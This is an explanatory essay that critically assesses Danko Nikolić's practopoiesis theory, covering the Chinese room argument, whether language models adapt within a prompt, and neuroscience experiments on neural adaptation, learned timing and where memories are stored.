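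In the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, a person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese messages by following a rulebook, so well that outsiders think they are writing to a Chinese speaker. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. Nikolić agrees, and attributes the lack of understanding to the room being a T1-system with rules that somebody else wrote. He argues that understanding arises when a system activates a concept it has acquired through its own interactions and checks it against the world. So strong AI, by which he means a machine that thinks and understands as people do, requires a T3-system.

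Searle had considered a robot with a camera, and replied that the person in the room would just receive the camera's signals as more symbols. He could say the same about a third traverse, since instructions for rewriting the rulebook are still instructions. Nikolić's answer will persuade only those who already believe that the right kind of interaction with the world amounts to understanding.

Nikolić also claimed that nobody could write such a rulebook in practice because there are too many possible sentences. Language models are a counterexample. A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, fit on ordinary storage devices and stay fixed while people use it, yet it can converse in Chinese on almost any subject. With enough time, a person could do its arithmetic by hand.

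The language models of 2025 and 2026 are also the best available test of the claim that human-level intelligence needs three traverses. They adapt within a prompt. A user can give a few examples of an invented sorting rule, and the model will apply it to new cards without any change to its weights. Many also work as agents that run a program, read the error message and try something else, so they act on outside feedback during a task. They do expert work in programming and mathematics. If they have only two traverses, training and activity, as is usually assumed, then T2-systems have achieved much of what Nikolić reserved for T3-systems.

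Someone sympathetic to the theory could count differently. The training method would be top-3, and the weights would be the ideatheca at top-2. The temporary state a model builds up while it reads a prompt would be top-1, and its output would be the top. Adapting within a prompt closely resembles anapoiesis, because in both a brief hint calls up specific knowledge from a general store. Antikythera's *Generality* similarly suggests that we are conscious of slow reasoning because its intermediate results have to go into something like a model's context window, the text the model can take into account at once.

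In this respect the model most resembles H.M., a patient who could not form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still hold a conversation and follow a film. Nikolić uses H.M. to show what remains of an agent when its learning stops. A model in use draws on what it learned in training but doesn't add to it, though it can keep notes in files, as H.M. could on paper.

Both readings weaken the original argument. The first makes the third traverse unnecessary for much intelligent behaviour. The second keeps the theory but makes Nikolić wrong that AI lacked a third traverse. It also depends on counting a temporary pattern of activity as a level, which his rules do not allow for recurrent networks. The theory also risks becoming circular, because if every system that turns out to be intelligent is given a third traverse after the fact, no machine could ever count against it.

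Nikolić's own recent answer is closer to the first count. In the interview *On AI, Brain, and Mind Research. Q&A with Danko Nikolić*, he says that today's AI still has two adaptive levels, the network and the algorithm that trains it. The missing third level would consist of "stateful gates", which rewire the network for about a second. He does not discuss how models adapt within a prompt. He credits their success to brute force, which he says works to some degree but requires astronomically growing resources, and he promises that gates would remove the need for huge amounts of data and computing power.

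In 2015, Nikolić argued that two traverses could not produce human-level intelligence at all, but he now argues largely from efficiency. The newer claim is easier to test. Researchers could train one network with gates and one without, using the same data and computing power, and compare how quickly each learns something new and how much it forgets.

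## Predictions about neurons, later tests and reception

Experiments with gated networks could show that a third traverse is useful, but not that brains have one. In 2015 Nikolić made three predictions that are more directly relevant to whether brains do. He predicted that neurons carry out mental operations mainly by adapting their responses, that they learn the rules by which they adapt, and that the brain stores long-term knowledge mainly outside its synapses.

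### Thinking by adapting

Nikolić reached the first prediction by asking what properties a mechanism for anapoiesis would need. It should work at the pace of recognition, recall and decision, which he puts at about 100 milliseconds to a second or two, slower than a neuron's spikes (the brief electrical pulses it sends) and faster than plasticity. It should also operate inside individual cells, since the network is already used to link the senses to movement, and it should change how the network responds. He thought neural adaptation fit these requirements. When a stimulus stays on, a neuron in the cortex typically fires vigorously at first and then, often within 100 to 200 milliseconds, much less.

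Nikolić rejects the idea that adapted neurons are merely tired. If they were, he argues, they should fire even less once the stimulus disappears. Instead, they often respond as strongly to its removal as they did to its arrival, and he and his colleagues found in 2009 that these off-responses were also more informative about what the stimulus had been. He concludes that an adapted neuron has made a "decision" not to fire. But the retina has separate cells that respond when a light goes off, and their signals can reach a cortical neuron through synapses that were idle while the light was on. Fatigue in only the synapses that were active during the light could therefore produce the same pattern, with no knowledge involved.

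The prediction would fail if people still recognised, remembered and decided as well as usual while a drug stopped their neurons from adapting but left the neurons' firing otherwise normal. Finding that patterns of adaptation match what a person perceives would only weakly support it, because any change in perception changes which neurons have been active, and therefore which have adapted.

Nikolić described a simpler, hypothetical experiment in *A First Test of Hierarchical Adaptations*, a Sapien Labs blog post from November 2019. In the knee-jerk reflex, sensory cells detect that the thigh muscle has stretched, and motor neurons in the spinal cord make it contract. An experimenter would give one sensory cell the same 3 units of stimulation while a person stood unburdened and while they carried an extra 10 kilograms. Nikolić predicts that the motor neuron will fire more when the muscle has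 to support more weight, and will adjust within about a second. If its response stayed fixed, or changed with no relation to the load, he would reject the hypothesis for this reflex and consider the result "a serious blow" to the theory.

Nikolić rightly says what would refute him, but a positive result would be weak evidence for his theory. A motor neuron that is helping to hold up a backpack already receives more excitation and is closer to firing, so the same 3 units would have a larger effect even if the cell itself had not changed. Chemical signals also adjust reflexes. Stratmann (2024) reports that blocking serotonin signalling with a drug can reduce the overall gain of motor neurons, meaning how strongly they respond to a given input. The drug does not affect how the gain differs between joints, so those differences must depend on another, unknown mechanism in the spinal cord. That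 mechanism could be the kind of adaptation Nikolić proposes, but there are many other possibilities.

Older experiments on the calf muscle count against the prediction that the response grows with the force needed. In the 1980s Charles Capaday and Richard Stein triggered a similar reflex electrically and found it weaker in walking than in standing, and weaker still in running. Nikolić could reply that a strong reflex would hinder running. That is plausible, but he would then have to predict that the reflex suits the task, which is harder to refute than a prediction about force.

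### Do neurons learn when to adapt?

If people think by adapting their neurons, then learning to think differently must change how the neurons adapt. Nikolić therefore predicts that neurons learn from experience when to adapt and when not to. Evidence that neurons of a given type always adapt in the same way to the same input, regardless of the animal's experience, would count against this prediction. Confirming it is harder because learning also changes synapses, so a neuron may seem to have changed how it adapts when only its input has changed. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to deliver identical input to the cell itself before and after learning.

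In a 2016 book chapter, "Testing the theory of practopoiesis using closed loops", Nikolić proposed experiments that let neurons influence the stimuli they receive. He explains a simple version in Sapien Labs' *Designing Experiments to Uncover Neuron Intelligence*. An electrode records one visual neuron in an anaesthetised animal facing a screen. Each spike moves an image on the screen one pixel to the left, and each second or so of silence moves it one pixel to the right. The experimenter notes where the image is after ten minutes, then repeats the run from other starting points. If the image ends up in random places, the neuron has done nothing especially intelligent. If it reliably ends up where the neuron responds to it, Nikolić would conclude that neurons pursue goals and that this one prefers stimulation.

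A neuron that learns nothing could pass this test. Suppose it fires only when the image is inside its receptive field, the part of the screen to which it responds. An image that starts to the left of the field drifts right while the neuron is silent, until it touches the field's left edge. The neuron then fires, which moves the image back to the left, so the image hovers at that edge for the rest of the run. An image that starts inside the field ends up at the same edge. Only an image that starts to the right of the field keeps drifting away, by up to 600 pixels in ten minutes.

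That last case is the informative one because, to bring the image back, the neuron would have to fire more while nothing was stimulating it, which a fixed neuron would not be expected to do. Nikolić mentions this possibility. He would also need a control neuron that received the same sequence of images without influencing it, in case the firing rose for some other reason. He leaves open whether neurons seek stimulation or avoid it, and his reflex-building neuron of 2015 kept the connections that removed its input, which suggests avoidance. The theory therefore seems compatible with either result.

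Others have run different kinds of closed-loop experiments. In 1969 Eberhard Fetz gave monkeys food when a single neuron in their motor cortex fired faster, and the monkeys learned to raise its firing rate. Brett Kagan and colleagues (2022) connected cultures of human or mouse neurons to a simplified game of Pong, and the cultures got better at returning the ball. In both experiments, the learning could have taken place in the connections among many cells.

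In *Visual exposure enhances stimulus encoding and persistence in primary cortex* (2021), Lazar, Lewis and colleagues measured how experience changes the responses of visual neurons. Nikolić helped design the study. The team recorded 443 units (single neurons or small clusters) in the primary visual cortex of five lightly anaesthetised adult cats. They flashed 34 letters and digits in random order, each for 100 milliseconds and usually 50 times, and compared early trials with late ones.

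The neurons' responses to different characters became more distinct. A standard measure of how far apart a unit's responses lie, relative to their variability, rose by 10.9% between 300 and 600 milliseconds into a trial, well after the flash. It did not change significantly in the first 300 milliseconds. Firing rates in the later window rose by 6.2%, but two of the cats showed better encoding with no change in average firing. A computer program also guessed the character from the recorded activity more accurately in late trials than in early ones. Its best accuracy ranged across sessions from 8% to 49.5% in early trials and from 16.5% to 59.6% in late trials, compared with about 3% by chance. In one longer session, with 150 repetitions per character, the improvement continued past the fiftieth repetition.

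The timing fits Nikolić's theory, and the responses depended on the neurons' history, as his second prediction requires. But Lazar and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model network whose units excite and inhibit one another and whose connections change by simple local rules. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2021), where the team worked, likewise attributed the improvement to "unsupervised changes in network computation". Nikolić considers this kind of explanation insufficient for a mind. The cats also couldn't act on what they saw, so the neurons got no feedback about whether a response had been useful. The experiment therefore does not distinguish his theory from ordinary plasticity.

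Better evidence for the second prediction comes from the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to time movements. Fredrik Johansson, Germund Hesslow and colleagues (2014) worked with ferrets whose higher brain regions they had disconnected. They stimulated the fibres that lead directly to Purkinje cells, the cerebellum's main output neurons, then gave a second signal after a fixed interval of a few hundred milliseconds. The cells learned to pause their firing at about the right moment. Because the first signal was a steady train of pulses, it gave no obvious clue to the timing, and the researchers concluded that the cell itself stores the interval. This is close to a neuron learning when not to fire, but it involves only one cell type and a simple timing task, and researchers still debate how the cell does it.

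### From adaptation to receptors

In *Where is the mind within the brain?*, Nikolić (2023) proposed that specific molecules carry out anapoiesis. Some receptors on a neuron are themselves ion channels and open within about a millisecond of a chemical signal arriving. A metabotropic receptor instead activates a G protein inside the cell, which can open or close separate ion channels. This process is slower and its effects last longer. If the channels let potassium out, the neuron becomes harder to excite and in effect drops out of the network for a while. Nikolić proposes that these proteins select a temporary subnetwork suited to the situation, and that cognition arises from this selection.

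If the proteins could turn just 20 groups of neurons on or off independently, they could select among 2²⁰ subnetworks, or about a million. Most would be useless, so the cells would still have to learn which ones to select.

The 2015 account relied on adaptation, an observed change in a neuron's firing that has many causes, including synaptic fatigue, while the new proposal specifies particular proteins that a drug or a genetic change can target. The timescale is also longer, since the announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) posted under the paper's title says that the selected subnetworks last for "the next few seconds or minutes". This is compatible with the older figure of up to two seconds if that figure describes how quickly a selection starts. A harder problem is that Nikolić wanted a mechanism separate from the network in 2015, but metabotropic receptors respond to chemicals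 that other neurons release, so the network's own activity helps to set the switches. He could call those chemicals mere triggers, as he does with "trickle-down information", provided the knowledge of how to respond is in the receiving cell.

Neuroscientists already accept much of this. Working on the small nerve circuit that drives a crab's stomach, Eve Marder and others showed that chemical modulators can make the same wiring produce different rhythms. Nikolić differs in claiming that such selection produces thought, rather than the computation that the selected network then performs. To test this, an experimenter could block the G protein-gated channels and see whether reasoning suffers more than sensation and movement. Mice that lack one major component of these potassium channels survive, although they are prone to seizures. Their survival is some evidence against a theory that gives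 the channels so central a role, but other channels may compensate.

The Purkinje cells offer some support here too. In 2015 Johansson and colleagues reported that blocking the metabotropic receptor mGluR7 disrupted the learned pause. So in at least one kind of cell, a receptor of the type Nikolić has in mind helps carry out a learned response.

### Where the brain keeps what it knows

The third prediction is that facts and skills that last for years are not stored mainly in the synapses. Nikolić suggests that they are stored in unknown structures that determine when and how a cell adapts. Only specialised mechanisms driven by gene expression could alter these structures. He argues that synapses belong to level top-1, so they can't also hold the ideatheca at top-2, and that they are too unstable to store memories for life.

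The argument from levels assumes that a synapse can do only one job, but synapses change on several timescales, from changes that fade in under a second to ones that last for months. The argument from instability is stronger, since many synapses do come and go. But Guang Yang, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues (2009) studied dendritic spines, the tiny bumps on which many synapses sit, in mice. They found that a small fraction of the new spines that formed during learning persisted, and estimated that some could last for the animal's lifetime. Cells also replace their proteins continually, so a store made of proteins elsewhere in the cell would have the same problem.

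Evidence that changing particular synapses is enough to remove or restore a particular memory would count against the prediction. Sadegh Nabavi, Roberto Malinow and colleagues (2014) came close to showing this in rats. They used light to activate nerve fibres that carry sound information to the amygdala, a region involved in fear, and paired the light with a shock until the rats feared it. A pattern of light pulses that weakens the synapses then removed the fear response, and a pattern that strengthens them restored it. Since the second pattern came without a shock, Nikolić could say that the memory had survived elsewhere and the synapses only gave access to it. That reply is harder to make for skills. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) shrank the spines that had recently grown in the motor cortex of mice learning to balance on a rotating rod, and the mice lost much of what they had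 learned. Shrinking other spines did not have this effect.

Research on engram cells seems at first to favour Nikolić. These neurons are active when an animal forms a memory and help to recall it. Tomás Ryan, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues (2015) trained mice to fear a place, then gave them a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The drug prevented the usual strengthening of synapses onto the engram cells, and the mice no longer froze when returned to the place. But they did freeze when the researchers activated the engram cells with light, so the memory had survived without the usual strengthening.

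Ryan and colleagues proposed that the memory survived in the pattern of connections between engram cells. Nikolić's prediction also excludes this, because he says the knowledge is not primarily in "the network architecture". The experiment therefore counts against the view that memory is only synaptic strength, but gives little support to his alternative. Marco Uytiepo, Anton Maximov and colleagues (2025) reconstructed engram cells in the mouse hippocampus about a week after learning. The cells had more of the junctions at which one nerve ending contacts several partners, but they did not connect preferentially to one another, which complicates Ryan and colleagues' proposal. Which feature of the wiring holds a memory remains unsettled, though the changes found in 2025 were still changes in wiring.

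An experiment on sea slugs comes closer to supporting Nikolić. Alexis Bédécarrats, David Glanzman and colleagues (2018) took RNA from slugs that had become more reactive after electric shocks and injected it into untrained slugs, which then also reacted for longer when touched. This suggests that something other than synapses can carry an effect of experience. But a general increase in reactivity is much simpler than memory of a fact or a skill, and the injected RNA may have worked by changing synapses. Overall, the evidence makes it likely that synapses do much of the storing, possibly with help from inside the cell. The third prediction has held up less well than the second.

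### How others have responded

Nikolić announced the theory to computational neuroscientists in March 2014 in a mailing-list message titled *cybernetics in the brain*. He said that he had found the "missing link" between physical events and mental phenomena, and asked for suggestions. No one else posted in the archived thread, although people may have replied to him privately. A computational neuroscience blog carried the same announcement (Nikolić, 2014).

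The theory also reached an audience outside neuroscience. Nikola Danaylov interviewed Nikolić for Singularity Weblog, a site about future technology, and in August 2015 the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies published Nikolić's own summary of the theory. On his website, Nikolić reports 1,484 downloads of the paper's initial version and 8,850 of the revised one. These figures indicate some curiosity, but they don't measure how many people read the paper or agreed with it.

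Independent authors have made at least some use of the theory. According to the encyclopaedia article *Adaptive system*, the biologist Alexei Sharov proposed that only eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus, can achieve all four of the theory's levels of organisation. His proposal applies the hierarchy to a new question but doesn't test the predictions about neurons. The 2016 chapter on closed loops, where one would expect experimenters to look, has had little visible influence; ScienceGate, an index of academic papers, lists about one citation for it.

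No well-known paper focuses on criticising practopoiesis, although less prominent ones may exist. The lack of criticism is hard to interpret, because specialists may think the theory is wrong or too abstract to test, or may not know it, and they seldom rebut theories that few of their colleagues use. In a comment on the knee-reflex post, one reader objected that closed loops are too slow to explain fast reactions to unexpected events. Nikolić can answer that feedback can adjust a reflex in advance, so that the reflex can then act quickly.

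Nikolić has mostly applied the theory to AI. AI-Kindergarten, which he described for Sapien Labs in 2020, is a proposal for raising robots with learning mechanisms modelled on both evolution and individual development. In his 2017 paper on why deep neural networks cannot match biological intelligence, he again argues that such networks lack a level of adaptation. In guided transfer learning, which he and two co-authors introduced in 2023, a network is first trained on a range of tasks to determine which of its connections should change easily and which should stay nearly fixed. This allows it to learn a new task from fewer examples.
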